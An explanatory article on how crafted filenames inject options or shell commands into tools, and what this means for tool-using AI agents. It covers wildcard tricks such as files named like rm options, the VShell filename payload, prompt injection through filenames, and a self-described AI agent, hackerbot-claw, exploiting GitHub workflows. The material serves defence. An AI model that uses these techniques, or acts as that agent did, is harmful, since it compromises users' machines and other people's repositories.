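# Argument and Wildcard Injection Through Crafted Filenames in Tool-Using AI Agents

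## How a filename becomes part of a command

Argument injection is a software weakness that lets outside data change how a command runs. A command-line program receives both its settings and its data as pieces of text called arguments, and it usually treats an argument that begins with a dash as an option, a setting that changes what the program does. If an outsider supplies such an argument where the programmer expected ordinary data, the outsider changes the program's settings. These arguments often come from filenames, because Unix-like systems let a file have almost any name and everyday commands pass names between programs as plain text.

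A tool-using agent is a language model in a program that lets it act, for example by running commands or editing files. Agents do much of their work with files that other people named, and they write commands that act on those files. This exposes them to the old Unix problem of crafted filenames. They also add a new problem, because the language model reads the filenames as text and may follow them as instructions.

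### From a request to a command

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a downloads folder. The model has no access to the folder. According to OpenAI's account of its shell tool, a model can only propose commands, and other code has to run them and return the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, the current folder and a list of available tools. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call. Bolin's example of a tool call is a request to run `ls`, the command that lists a folder, and report the output. The agent runs `ls`, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

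By the second round, the filenames are part of the text from which the model produces its next command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works similarly. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists command outputs among the contents of the model's context window, alongside the conversation, file contents and the user's standing instructions. Codex labels a listing as the output of a particular call. The label identifies the text's source but doesn't stop the model from acting on what the text contains.

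A filename can enter a command in several ways. The model may copy the name into a command it writes, such as one that moves the file. It may instead write a wildcard, a pattern such as `*` that the shell replaces with the matching filenames, so the command can include names that were never in the model's context. Or the model may fill in a parameter of a tool, and the tool wrapper (the code between the model and a command-line program) turns that parameter into an argument. Each route exposes the name to different software, and a name that is harmless on one route can cause trouble on another.

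### What Unix allows in a name

The Open Group's *Definitions* (2024), part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, defines a filename as a sequence of bytes that contains neither a slash nor the zero byte. A filename can therefore use 254 of the 256 possible byte values, up to a maximum length that varies between systems. The slash is excluded because it separates the components of a pathname, which is the whole route to a file, and the zero byte is excluded because it marks the end of a string. For example, the pathname `/usr/bin/sh` contains the filenames `usr`, `bin` and `sh`.

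The filesystem allows every other byte because no other byte has a special meaning to it. A dash is special to `ls`, a dollar sign to the shell, and a newline to any program that expects one name per line. So a filename can start with a dash, contain spaces or line breaks, or include shell metacharacters, which are characters the shell treats specially, such as semicolons and dollar signs. It can also contain bytes that don't form a valid character in any encoding the user's programs expect.

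The standard does describe a safer subset of "portable" filenames, which use only letters, digits, periods, underscores and hyphens. The Open Group separately advises that applications should avoid a hyphen as the first character, because such names can cause problems as command-line arguments. This advice doesn't limit what the system accepts. Wheeler (2009, since updated) argues in *Fixing Unix/Linux/POSIX Filenames* that systems should forbid the worst names. The standards committee has so far declined. Its 2024 edition still permits control characters, including the newline, and instead adds ways for a few commands to exchange lists of names separated by the zero byte.

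A newline in a filename can mislead an agent as early as the directory listing. If the listing shows one name per line, a name that contains a newline takes up two lines, and nothing in the text marks them as a single file. The model may then issue commands about two files that don't exist.

### What a shell does with a line

Most of what happens to a name afterwards depends on the shell, the program that turns a typed command line into the running of other programs. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024) fixes the order of its work. Take a folder that holds `budget.txt`, `final plan.md` and `notes.txt`, a variable called `report` whose value is `final plan.md`, and this line, which counts words and saves the result in a file called `counts`:

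```
wc -w "$report" *.txt > counts
```

1. The shell cuts the line into tokens at unquoted spaces and at operators. Here it gets six: `wc`, `-w`, `"$report"`, `*.txt`, `>` and `counts`. Characters such as the semicolon, the vertical bar and the ampersand count as operators at this stage.
2. It parses the tokens and finds one command, with its output redirected to a file.
3. It replaces `$report` with the variable's value. Command substitution belongs to the same stage: where a line contains a command inside `$( )` or backquotes, the shell runs that command and puts its output in the line.
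4. It splits the results of step 3 at spaces, tabs and newlines, but only those that stood outside double quotes. The quotes around `$report` keep `final plan.md` in one piece. Without them `wc` would look for two files, `final` and `plan.md`.
5. It replaces `*.txt` with the matching names, `budget.txt` and `notes.txt`.
6. It removes the quotation marks that were in the original line.
7. It opens `counts` for the output, drops the `>` and its target from the list, and starts `wc` with what remains.

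This leaves the argument vector, the list of separate strings that a program receives when it starts: `wc`, `-w`, `final plan.md`, `budget.txt`, `notes.txt`. Bash, the most familiar shell on Linux, adds an early stage that expands lists in braces. According to GNU's *Shell Expansions*, only brace expansion, word splitting and filename expansion can ordinarily turn one word of the line into several.

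The shell looks for operators in step 1, before it has fetched any variable's value or any filename. A semicolon in a name that arrives in step 3 or step 5 is therefore an ordinary character and can't separate two commands. But if a program or a model pastes the name into the command line before the shell reads it, the semicolon is there in step 1, and the shell treats it as if the user had typed it. Putting double quotes around the pasted name helps only partly, because the dollar sign and the backquote keep their special meaning inside them. A variable in double quotes doesn't have this problem, because the shell doesn't search the fetched value for commands.

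The shell also expands wildcards after splitting, so it doesn't split the names it finds in step 5. If a bare `*` matched `final plan.md`, the name would remain one argument despite its space.

None of the seven steps gives dashes this protection. The shell has no record of which options `wc` accepts, so it passes along a string that begins with a dash like any other. Quoting the string makes no difference, because the shell removes the quotation marks before the program starts. `ls "-l"` and `ls -l` therefore produce the same argument vector.

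### A file named -l

Now add a fourth file to the folder, with the two-character name `-l`. The user, or an agent, runs:

```
ls *
```

The shell replaces the asterisk with the names in the folder. (It leaves out names that begin with a dot, which Unix treats as hidden.) In the plainest sort order the dash comes before the letters, and `ls` starts with this argument vector:

```
argv[0]   ls
argv[1]   -l
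argv[2]   budget.txt
argv[3]   final plan.md
argv[4]   notes.txt
```

`ls` treats the argument `-l` as an option that selects the long format, with sizes, dates and permissions. The other three strings are operands, which the program acts on. So the user gets a detailed listing of three files, and the fourth, named `-l`, is missing. The argument vector would have been the same if the user had typed `-l` and the three names by hand. `ls` can't distinguish the two cases because the vector doesn't record whether a string was typed or came from a filename.

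A filename such as `-l` can act as an option even when it comes after other filenames. Some language settings sort names as if the dash were absent, which would put `-l` between `final plan.md` and `notes.txt`. Traditional programs stop looking for options at the first operand, so they would treat `-l` in that position as a file. The GNU versions of the basic commands, which most Linux systems use, generally keep looking. GNU's *Argument Syntax* explains that the GNU library reorders the argument vector so that options count wherever they appear.

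In a similar case from Wheeler's *Filenames and Pathnames in Shell* (2010), a folder contains a file named `-n`, and the command `cat *`, which should print every file, prints the others with numbered lines. Both results are harmless, but the same mechanism does real damage with commands that delete files or change who may read them. Even the harmless version is a problem for an agent, because the output goes back into the model's context with one file missing and the model bases its next step on it. A person who checks commands before they run gets little warning, because the command they see contains an asterisk, which the shell replaces with the filenames afterwards.

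### Starting a program without a shell

On Unix, a program can start another program without a shell by calling one of the `exec` functions and supplying the argument vector itself. According to the manual page *exec(3p)*, a C program started this way receives a count of its arguments and an array of pointers to them. No shell parses a command line, so nothing splits words, expands patterns or removes quotation marks. If the caller passes an asterisk to `ls`, `ls` looks for a file named `*`. Spaces, semicolons and dollar signs in a filename are also treated as ordinary characters.

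Avoiding the shell does not solve the whole problem. Wheeler's 2009 essay includes a short Python program that gets the names in a folder from the operating system, puts them in a list after the word `cat`, and starts `cat` with that list, without using a shell. If one of the files is named `-n`, the output is still numbered, because `cat` itself interprets the dash and receives the same string with or without a shell.

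*CWE-88*, the entry on argument injection in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends that programmers pass arguments as separate items of an array where they can, and it rates this measure's effectiveness as high. An array prevents one value from turning into several arguments, which is the case that the entry's general description mostly addresses. It does nothing about a value that is already a complete argument and starts with a dash.

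Agents use both forms, sometimes within one product. Bolin's listing of the Codex shell tool declares the command as an array, but his sample of an actual call contains the single string `cat README.md`. An array can still invoke a shell if its first item is the shell and a later item is a whole command line, and then all seven steps apply.

### Four readers of one name

Up to four pieces of software interpret a file's name before an agent finishes with the file, and each can fail in a different way.

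A command-line program's option parser sorts its arguments into options and operands. Argument injection occurs when the parser treats data from an untrusted source as an option. MITRE lists this weakness as CWE-88. When a wildcard supplies the option, as in the `ls *` example, it is called wildcard injection. In MITRE's own example, which has no wildcard, a program accepts a filename from outside and checks that it contains only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. This check excludes every metacharacter and slash but allows the name `-aR`. When the program runs `ls -l` on that name, `ls` treats it as options and lists the whole directory and everything beneath it.

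When a command goes through the shell, part of a filename can run as code. This is command injection (CWE-78), which the University of Bamberg's *CWE-78* page defines as building an operating-system command from outside input without neutralising the special elements in it. The terms overlap because MITRE files argument injection under a broader class, CWE-77, that also has "command injection" in its title. In practice, argument injection means the intended program misreads the filename and runs with an unintended option, whereas in command injection the shell misreads it and runs an unintended command.

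A path resolver is the code, mostly in the operating system, that follows a pathname component by component until it reaches a file. Software can mistake a pathname that leads outside a permitted directory for one that stays inside it, and this can happen in two ways. In path traversal (CWE-22), the pathname contains the component `..`, which refers to the parent directory, so it can lead out of the directory where it seemed to start. In link following, the pathname includes a symbolic link, a file that points to another location and can have an ordinary name. A single filename can't contain a slash, so it can't specify a path through several directories. The risk arises when software joins names into pathnames or accepts whole pathnames from an archive or a model.

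The language model is the newest component that can misread a filename. It does so through prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which a malicious user types the text, from indirect injection, in which the model retrieves material containing it. A filename in a folder listing belongs to the indirect form. The paper takes its account of this form from earlier work by Greshake and colleagues, who traced the weakness to a blurred boundary between data and instructions.

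A programmer can look up the rules for the other three readers, such as which characters the shell treats as special or which strings a program takes as options. No such list exists for a language model, because any wording might influence it, including plain letters and spaces that would pass every check designed for the other three. Conversely, a file named `-l` contains no metacharacter, no path to another location and no instruction to the model, yet it changes what `ls` does. A measure that fully protects one reader can therefore leave the others unprotected.

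### Who chose the name, and whose command it is

An attacker only has to get a file with a chosen name into a folder where the agent will work. The file can be empty, because a wildcard matches only names. Wheeler warns about unpacking "tar" or "zip" archives from someone else and about folders in which other people can create files, such as a shared drive or a disk that belongs to someone else's virtual machine. Agents that work on software can also encounter such files during routine tasks. For example, a user clones a public repository and asks for a summary. A stranger opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files), and an agent checks out the changed files to review them. A website stores an upload under the name the visitor gave it, and an agent later sorts the folder. In these cases, the attacker has neither an account on the machine nor a way to type anything to the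 agent.

People also create odd filenames by accident, for example by mistyping a command. If a command later misreads one as an option, it can ruin hours of work without anyone intending harm. The misreading becomes a security problem when the command runs with rights that the person who named the file lacks. If that person runs the command with their own rights, the filename gains them nothing, because they could have typed the option themselves.

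An agent's commands usually run with the user's rights. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the terminal, including build tools, package managers and scripts. How much a person checks first depends on the settings. One mode asks before every file edit and shell command, while another leaves most of the review to an automatic classifier. The limits can also differ between tools within a single agent. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which restricts file and network access from outside the model. The sandbox doesn't cover tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. Bolin notes that those tools are responsible for their own guardrails. A command injected through a crafted filename may therefore be strictly limited when the agent handles the file through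 one tool, but have full access to the user's account when it uses another.

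## Filenames mistaken for options

Wildcard injection, in which a filename reaches a program through a wildcard and works as an option, does damage only when four conditions all hold:

1. An attacker can create or rename a file in a folder that the wildcard covers.
2. The wildcard can expand to a string that begins with a dash.
3. The program still accepts options at the position where that string arrives.
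4. The program has an option that does harm, and a filename can spell it out in full.

The `ls *` example meets the first three conditions and is harmless only because `ls` options just change the listing. Each filename becomes a single argument and can't contain a slash, which limits the options a name can spell out in full. Some still fit easily, because GNU long options can carry a value after an equals sign. For example, a file named `--width=40` would set the line width that `ls` uses.

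### Juranic's demonstrations

The best-known account of the danger is *Back To The Future* (Juranic, 2014), by the head of the security company DefenseCode. It first describes an informal poll of Unix administrators and security specialists. Only two of 20 knew that wildcards were risky because a file could have the same name as an option, and one of those two had heard it years before in a basic course. The poll covered people Juranic happened to talk to, so it can't give a rate for the profession, but it does suggest that experienced people had missed the problem.

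The simplest demonstration uses `rm`, the command that deletes files. A folder held three directories, three text files and one empty file, whose name combined two of `rm`'s options: one deletes directories with everything in them, and the other skips confirmation. Without options `rm` refuses to delete directories, so `rm *` should have left the three directories in place. Instead it deleted them along with the text files. Juranic recorded the argument vector with `strace`, a tool that logs a program's requests to the operating system:

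```
argv[0]   rm
argv[1]   DIR1
argv[2]   DIR2
argv[3]   DIR3
argv[4]   file1.txt
argv[5]   file2.txt
argv[6]   file3.txt
argv[7]   (the crafted name)
```

Only the crafted file survived. `rm` had taken its name as an option, so the file was never among the things to delete.

In the other four cases, the root user, who has full rights on a Unix machine, runs a routine command in a folder where an ordinary user has left files.

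| Program | What root meant to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `chown` | Give the PHP files to the account `nobody` | The ordinary user became their owner |
| `chmod` | Remove all permissions from the files | Everyone could read, change and run them |
| `tar` | Pack the files into an archive | `tar` started the ordinary user's program with root's rights |
| `rsync` | Copy C source files to another machine | `rsync` started the ordinary user's program with root's rights |

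In every case the administrator assumed that the program would treat everything the wildcard produced as a file. Putting the option delimiter `--` before the wildcard, or starting the pattern with `./`, would have prevented all five outcomes.

These are staged examples, but testers have found the same weakness in working systems. *Revisiting an Old Friend*, a late 2014 article on the security blog Insinuator, describes a penetration test in which the testers uploaded files with crafted names to an FTP server. A script running as root later archived the folder with a wildcard, which gave them root privileges on the machine. They needed only permission to upload, not an account that could run commands. The article's writer had drafted most of it before finding Juranic's paper, and gave Juranic full credit.

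### Why an option can come last

In the `rm` demonstration, the crafted name came last, after six ordinary operands. It still worked because GNU programs accept options after the first operand. An `rm` that followed the POSIX rule would have treated everything from `DIR1` onwards as an operand, and would have deleted the crafted file and the three text files but not the directories.

GNU programs usually accept options after operands. GNU's *Common options* gives the example of `sort -r passwd -t :`, which works like `sort -r -t : passwd`. GNU's *Standards for Command Line Interfaces* describes this behaviour as a GNU extension that departs from POSIX. Users can restore the POSIX order, in which options come before operands, by setting the `POSIXLY_CORRECT` environment variable. A few GNU programs always keep the POSIX order because their later operands may begin with a dash. For example,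 `nice` starts another program and must not interpret that program's options as its own.

The extension makes some otherwise careful scripts unsafe. Kerrisk (2004), in *getopt() argument permuting considered risky*, gave the example of a script that runs `grep` with a fixed search text followed by a filename from a user. On a GNU system, `grep` can mistake that filename for an option. This can't happen on other Unix systems, because the filename comes after the first operand, the search text. A programmer who had followed the rules on those systems would have had no reason to expect the problem after moving the script to Linux.

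Kerrisk asked the maintainers of the GNU C library to consider removing the reordering. If they kept it, Kerrisk wanted Linux distributors to set `POSIXLY_CORRECT` by default. Another participant objected that the variable would also change a lot of useful behaviour in GNU tools. Kerrisk then proposed a separate variable that would affect only the order of options. GNU has kept the reordering as the library's default.

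Removing it would have reduced the problem but not ended it, because a crafted name often sorts first, and every program accepts options in that position. Schnalke (2015) imagined a system in which programs recognised options only at the start, all options began with a dash, and the dash sorted last, and concluded that the problem would not exist there. But even in that system, if a folder contained only a file named `-l`, `ls *` would expand to `ls -l`.

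### Dashed names that stay operands

Whether a program treats a dashed filename as an option depends on the string it receives, so the same file can be dangerous to one command and harmless to another. For example, a subfolder called `photos` might contain a file named `-l`. With `ls photos/*`, `ls` receives `photos/-l` and treats it as a pathname because it starts with `p` rather than a dash. If the user or agent moves into the subfolder and runs `ls *`, `ls` receives `-l` and treats it as an option.

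A pattern that begins with `./` gives the same protection in the current folder. The prefix means "this folder", so `./*` expands to `./-l`, which refers to the same file but begins with a dot. According to ShellCheck, a tool that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, no program will treat such a string as an option. Programs that search subfolders themselves also avoid this mistake. For example, `ls -R` has already finished reading its options when it finds a file named `-l` in a subfolder.

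A fixed beginning in the pattern also works, because `report*` can only match names that start with `report`. A fixed ending is much weaker, because `*.txt` matches a file named `-l.txt`. `ls` would parse that name as a group of one-letter options, accept the `l`, reject the full stop and quit with an error. Other options accept free text as a value, so the ending becomes part of that text. This is why the pattern `*.php` didn't prevent the attack in Juranic's `chown` case.

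Wildcard injection can also reach a program indirectly. This loop counts the words in each file separately:

```
for name in *; do wc "$name"; done
```

The wildcard is in the first part of the line, and a quoted variable passes the filename to `wc` in the second. If the folder contains a file named `-l`, `wc` still receives `-l` as an option. With no file to count, it waits for text from standard input, normally the keyboard. This fits the definition because the wildcard supplied the option and the variable only passed it on.

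A file named `-` falls just outside the definition because its name changes no setting. But many programs, by convention, take a lone dash to mean standard input, so they read that instead of the file.

### Earlier reports

Juranic said that, as far as he knew, the techniques had not come up before. In his announcement on Full Disclosure, a public mailing list for security flaws, he explained that he had wanted to warn the makers of Unix systems first, but he published early because some blog entries had mentioned part of the research.

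Readers of the list disputed within hours that the behaviour was new. Zalewski (2014), a security researcher, replied that others had described it one or two decades earlier, and pointed to *The Unix-Haters Handbook* and Wheeler's articles. Kivimäki (2014) called the behaviour well documented and decades old.

In *command line options*, der Mouse (April 1988) discussed a trick that another participant had already called time-honoured. People who knew the shell put an empty file named `-i` in important folders. If a novice then typed `rm *`, the shell passed `-i` to `rm`, which asked before each deletion. Der Mouse jokingly hoped that no filename in the folder began with a control character or any character from the space to the comma. Those characters sort before the dash, so `rm` would have received that filename first and treated `-i` as an ordinary operand.

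Seven months later, *Fun with \** (Wiener, 1988) described the trick in reverse. A user types `rm -i *` and expects to confirm each deletion, but the first file in the folder is named after the option that turns off confirmation, so `rm` deletes everything without asking. Wiener knew that `--` would prevent this but doubted many people would make a habit of typing it. By July 1989 the same trap had come up in a newsgroup for Unix questions. Someone asked how to remove a file called `-l`, and Friedl (1989) warned about the trap in *When is a file name not a file name?*

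*The Unix-Haters Handbook*, a 1994 collection of Unix complaints, includes a 1990 message about a student who lost his files to `rm *` because his home directory contained a file named `-r`. The book attributes the loss to a combination of three design choices: the shell expands wildcards instead of leaving that to the program, options and operands share one list, and filenames can contain almost anything. Juranic gave essentially the same explanation twenty years later.

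Attackers also used the mechanism before the 2014 paper. In *Shell wildcards considered dangerous?*, Guninski (2019) cited a 2003 Debian security notice about wu-ftpd, an FTP server, as a remote version of the problem. Schwartz (2024) found that *Bash Pitfalls*, an online guide to common scripting mistakes, included a warning about filenames with leading dashes by 2009 at the latest. Juranic's claim to a new discovery is therefore wrong. The 2014 paper did add a compact set of demonstrations that the problem could do much more than delete files, and judging by the poll, many administrators needed them.

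### Whose mistake it is

Several respondents blamed the person who writes the command. Vissarionov (2014) joked that Captain Obvious's dying words were a reminder to use `--`. Stamfest (2014) thought the main problem was that nobody used it. A commenter on Slashdot's *Exploiting Wildcards On Linux/Unix* attributed the risk to developers who don't know what they are doing, rather than to wildcards themselves.

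Lindridge (2014) blamed the programs and suggested that `rm` could check whether any of its options was also the name of a file it was about to delete, and refuse to continue without an explicit override. steel-wing (2014) wrongly objected that `rm` would receive a crafted name with spaces as several arguments. Faye (2014) wrote a small program that prints its arguments and ran it on a folder with such a name, and Bash delivered the name whole. Faye also noted that `*` doesn't match the special entries for the current and parent folders, and concluded that the danger was real but smaller than people usually described.

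With that correction, Lindridge's check is at least possible: `rm` could look for a file with the same name as the option it received. The result would still be a guess, because `rm` can't distinguish a `-i` the user typed from one that came from a filename matched by a wildcard. It would therefore also stop a user who meant the option and happened to have such a file. Every other program with a harmful option would need a similar check.

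Others wanted to fix the problem in the shell. Schwarz (2014) proposed that Bash put quotation marks and backslashes around the names it finds. Pennock (2014) showed that this can't work, because most quoted and escaped forms of an option reach the program as the plain option, and the one form that keeps a backslash names a different file. Another participant (2014) suggested that the shell issue a warning, and Stamfest suggested that it automatically insert `--` when a matched name starts with a dash. Neither idea has this flaw, although Stamfest's would only work with programs that recognise the delimiter.

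Pennock argued that an application has a design flaw if it stores files under names chosen by an attacker, whatever happens to the files later. He also advised organisations to give people a vetted script for each job instead of having them type raw `rm` or `rsync` commands in folders with untrusted files.

In remarks quoted in The Register's *Oh SNAP! Old-school '80s Unix hack to smack OSX, iOS, Red Hat?*, the security consultancy SEC Consult called the behaviour a design problem in Unix as a whole. It said that no simple patch could fix the problem and that the way the system interacts with files would need a complete redesign. In a short check of Ubuntu, it had found at least five vulnerable commands that were not in Juranic's paper.

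Even people who dismissed the paper accepted part of this. Zalewski agreed that the behaviour was counterintuitive and led to security problems, but thought a change was very unlikely. Delalande (2014) asked what Linux distributors could do about it, short of disabling wildcards. Ten years later, Schwartz also said it had not been fixed because the shell has to remain compatible with scripts from the 1990s and earlier.

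User error is a weak explanation for why the problem persists, even though the writer of any single unsafe command is at fault for not making it safe. Wiener predicted in 1988 that people wouldn't learn to type `--`, and 26 years later Stamfest complained that they hadn't. The short, natural form of the command is unsafe, but it works correctly in almost every folder, so users rarely have a reason to change the habit.

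### When an agent writes the wildcard

The mechanism is the same in a tool-using agent, but the model writes the command, and whether a shell expands it depends on the agent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, inspected the source code of six public agent systems at fixed versions. Codex passes the model's command to a new shell, SWE-agent sends it to a Bash session that stays open, LangChain's tool writes it to a shell's input, and Terminal-Bench types it into an interactive shell. In all four, the shell expands any unquoted asterisk in the command.

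In the code that Li and colleagues examined, OpenHands splits the command into arguments itself and starts the program without a shell. A wildcard therefore can't supply an option unless the program is itself a shell. A filename that starts with a dash can still act as an option if the model copies it into the command. AutoGen saves the model's code in a temporary file and runs that file, so wildcards expand as usual if the code is a shell script.

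Models are fairly good at writing commands for awkward filenames. *QuoteBench* has 56 tasks, including hostile filenames, wildcard searches and bulk renaming, and a model must complete each with a single Bash program. Harder versions add hazards such as quotation marks, line breaks and leading dashes. When the program was passed directly to Bash, six leading model configurations passed between 91.1% and 100% of the tasks. These scores combine all the hazards, so they don't show how often models fail on filenames with leading dashes. The test also sets a defined task with a known end state, whereas the user's request would not mention an attacker's file.

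A model that writes a bare `*` may get no sign that anything went wrong. Li and colleagues found that between 23.4% and 47.0% of failing commands, depending on the group of runs, still reported success to the system. ShellCheck warns that when `rm` mistakes a filename for an option, it reports success even though the file is still there. An agent that relies on this signal will continue as if the folder were empty.

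Research on agent security treats filenames as attacker-controlled, but mainly because the model reads them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant that sorts a user's Downloads folder, where an attacker controls file contents and filenames and wants the agent to run insecure shell commands. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) also lists filenames among the inputs an attacker can control. Both papers address text that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions. Wildcard injection can work without this, even if the filename never enters the model's context.

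General web and research-paper searches found no public case in which a crafted filename exploited a wildcard in an agent's own command. Such a case may still exist, because these searches don't cover every news report or vulnerability record. The closest evidence concerns accidents rather than attacks. To design their tasks, Li and colleagues collected 86 incidents from their own sessions with coding agents and screened 412 public reports, keeping 17 in which a model had built a faulty command. The kinds of failure they drew from this material include leading dashes and hostile filenames, but they didn't set out to measure how often each kind occurs.

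The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety. Each of the four conditions can hold when an agent works in a stranger's repository or a folder of uploads, and an attack would be easy to overlook. A log of the agent's commands would show the asterisk but not the filenames that replaced it. To find the cause, an investigator would need the argument vector, which Juranic had to record with a separate tool, or a copy of the folder as it was when the command ran.

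## Filenames run as shell commands

In command injection, a shell runs part of a filename as a command. The filename has to contain shell metacharacters, and some program, script or model has to paste it into text that a shell then reads as a command line. A wildcard can't trigger this, although it is enough to deliver the filename used in wildcard injection, such as `-l`, which contains no characters special to a shell.

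### One name, two results

Suppose a folder holds `budget.txt` and a file named `notes; date`. (`date` is a harmless command that prints the current date and time.) The user counts the words in both files:

```
wc -w *
```

`wc` starts with the arguments `-w`, `budget.txt` and `notes; date`. The semicolon has no effect, because the shell looks for operators before it expands the asterisk.

Now suppose a program takes the second name from the folder, adds it to the end of the text `wc -w` and gives the result to a shell. The shell receives this line:

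```
wc -w notes; date
```

Here the semicolon separates two commands. The first fails because there is no file named `notes`, and the second prints the date. Whoever named the file could have chosen almost any command, and someone else's program would have run it with its own permissions. Wildcard injection is narrower because it gives the attacker only the options that the intended program has.

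A name gets this second chance whenever a program hands finished text to a shell. The Open Group lists the places a shell can read commands from: a file, the string after its `-c` option, and the C functions `system()` and `popen()`. Other languages have their own versions, such as `execSync` in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. A script can also send text back to the shell that is running it, with the command `eval`. According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *eval(1p)*, `eval` joins its arguments with spaces into a new command, which the shell then reads and executes. These two loops therefore behave differently:

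```
for name in *; do echo "$name"; done
for name in *; do eval "echo $name"; done
```

For the second file, the first loop prints `notes; date`. The second loop prints `notes` and then today's date, because `eval` makes the shell run `echo notes; date` as two commands.

Without a step like this, the shell doesn't look for commands inside a filename. That holds even for `echo $(ls)`, where the shell runs `ls` and puts the listing into the line, because the standard forbids further command substitution in the result. The shell may still split the names at spaces or expand an asterisk inside one, so a script can work on the wrong files.

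The usual protections against wildcard injection don't help here, because the shell still runs two commands. The option delimiter changes the pasted line to `wc -w -- notes; date`, and the `./` prefix changes it to `wc -w ./notes; date`.

When a model copies a filename into a command, the shell parses the name as part of that command, so safety depends on how the model quotes it. The leading models in Li and colleagues' tests usually handled awkward names correctly. But a model's careful quoting doesn't protect against filenames that other code, such as a build script or the agent program itself, inserts into a command.

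### Why double quotes don't stop it

Programmers often try to solve the problem by putting double quotes around the pasted name. This works for `notes; date`, because a semicolon is an ordinary character inside double quotes. It fails for a file named `notes $(date)`:

```
wc -w "notes $(date)"
```

The shell runs `date`, and `wc` then looks for a file whose name is the word `notes` followed by the current date.

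Double quotes keep text together as one argument, but the shell still substitutes values inside them, as in `"$report"`. It therefore also runs any command between `$(` and `)`. A filename can also contain a double quote, which ends the quotation early. The shell substitutes nothing inside single quotes, but an apostrophe in the filename ends them early too.

A quoted variable looks similar but is safe with both names, as this table shows:

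| How the name reaches `wc` | `notes; date` | `notes $(date)` |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard: `wc -w *` | Correct file | Correct file |
| Quoted variable: `wc -w "$name"` | Correct file | Correct file |
| Unquoted variable: `wc -w $name` | Two wrong filenames | Two wrong filenames |
| Pasted without quotes | Shell runs `date` | Shell runs `date` |
| Pasted inside double quotes | Correct file | Shell runs `date` |
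| `eval "wc -w $name"` | Shell runs `date` | Shell runs `date` |

The third row is a bug but not command injection, because the shell only splits the name at its space.

### The VShell filename

*The Silent, Fileless Threat of VShell*, published by the security company Trellix in August 2025, describes malware that relied on this mistake. The attack began with a spam email that offered ten yuan for answering a survey about beauty products. The email had a RAR archive attached, containing a file whose name began like a PDF's and continued with an encoded shell command. If a shell ran that command, it downloaded a script, which chose a program to suit the machine's processor. That program then fetched VShell, a backdoor that gives an attacker remote control, and ran it in memory under the name of an ordinary system process.

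Antivirus programs don't usually scan filenames, according to Trellix. iTNews tested the file on VirusTotal, which runs many commercial scanners, and none flagged it (*Attackers weaponise Linux file names as malware vectors*).

Accounts of the attack disagree about what triggers the payload in the filename. Trellix says at one point that extracting the archive does nothing by itself, but its conclusion says that unpacking the archive or listing its contents in a script is enough. Trellix also blames loops over `*`, `echo`, `printf` and logging tools. iTNews repeated the broader claim that any command that expands and processes filenames could trigger the payload.

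The order in which a shell works settles most of this:

| Operation | Does a shell read the name as code? |
|---|---|
| Extracting the archive | No |
| Listing the folder with `ls` | No |
| Looping over the files with `for f in *` | No |
| Printing the name with `echo $f` or `printf` | No |
| Passing the name to `eval` | Yes |
| Pasting the name into the text after `bash -c` | Yes |
| Writing the name to a log | Only if the logging tool builds a shell command from it |

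Trellix's examples fit the table. The company triggered the infection with a script that loops over the files and passes each name to `eval`. The four alternatives it offers do the same, and two of them also paste the name into the text of a new `bash -c` command, which would be unsafe even without `eval`. No example shows a plain loop, listing or `echo` running the payload. The confusion seems to come from equating "expands" with "evaluates". A shell expands a wildcard into filenames without evaluating them.

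An agent that unpacks such an archive and lists the folder hasn't run the payload. The next command can run it if the model copies the filename into that command without proper quoting, or if the agent runs an existing script that contains `eval`. Trellix suggests that backup and audit scripts are likely to be affected, but the only script it shows running the payload is its own test. It is unknown how often the attack worked on real machines.

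### Changed files in a GitHub workflow

A campaign in February 2026 found a script that pasted filenames into a command. The script ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running scripts automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a new pull request or comment. The repository's owners write these scripts in files called workflows. Before GitHub gives a script to the shell, it replaces any expression between `${{` and `}}` with a value, such as the title of a pull request or the output of an earlier step. The shell receives only the finished text, with nothing to separate the owners' words from the inserted values.

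*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an account of the same name that searched public repositories for exploitable workflows between 21 February and 2 March. Its targets included projects from Microsoft, Datadog and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. The usual roles were reversed, since the attacker presented itself as an AI agent, possibly with a person guiding it, and the script that mishandled the filename was ordinary Bash with no model involved.

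Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper described the attacks from Datadog's perspective in *When an AI agent came knocking*. They counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from the account, across nine repositories and six organisations, between 27 February and 2 March. The number of successful attacks is less certain. Sharma gives four, five and six in different parts of the same article. In the final summary, Sharma counts five of seven targets as compromised, as does InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*.

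Only the Datadog attack used filenames. Two other attacks hid a command in a Git branch name, which a workflow then pasted into a script in the same way. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and came from a different mistake. A Trivy workflow ran code from a stranger's pull request and exposed an access token. The attacker used the token to make the repository private and delete years of releases.

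Datadog's workflow collected the names of changed documentation files in one step and pasted the list into a script in the next:

```
FILES="${{ steps.changed_files.outputs.files }}"
```

If a pull request changed a file named `notes $(date).md`, GitHub would turn this into:

```
FILES="notes $(date).md"
```

The shell would run `date` while setting the variable. The double quotes would not prevent this, for the reason given above. Sharma's summary puts the flaw in the script's later loop over the list, but the command would already have run by then. The loop alone would only have split the names at their spaces.

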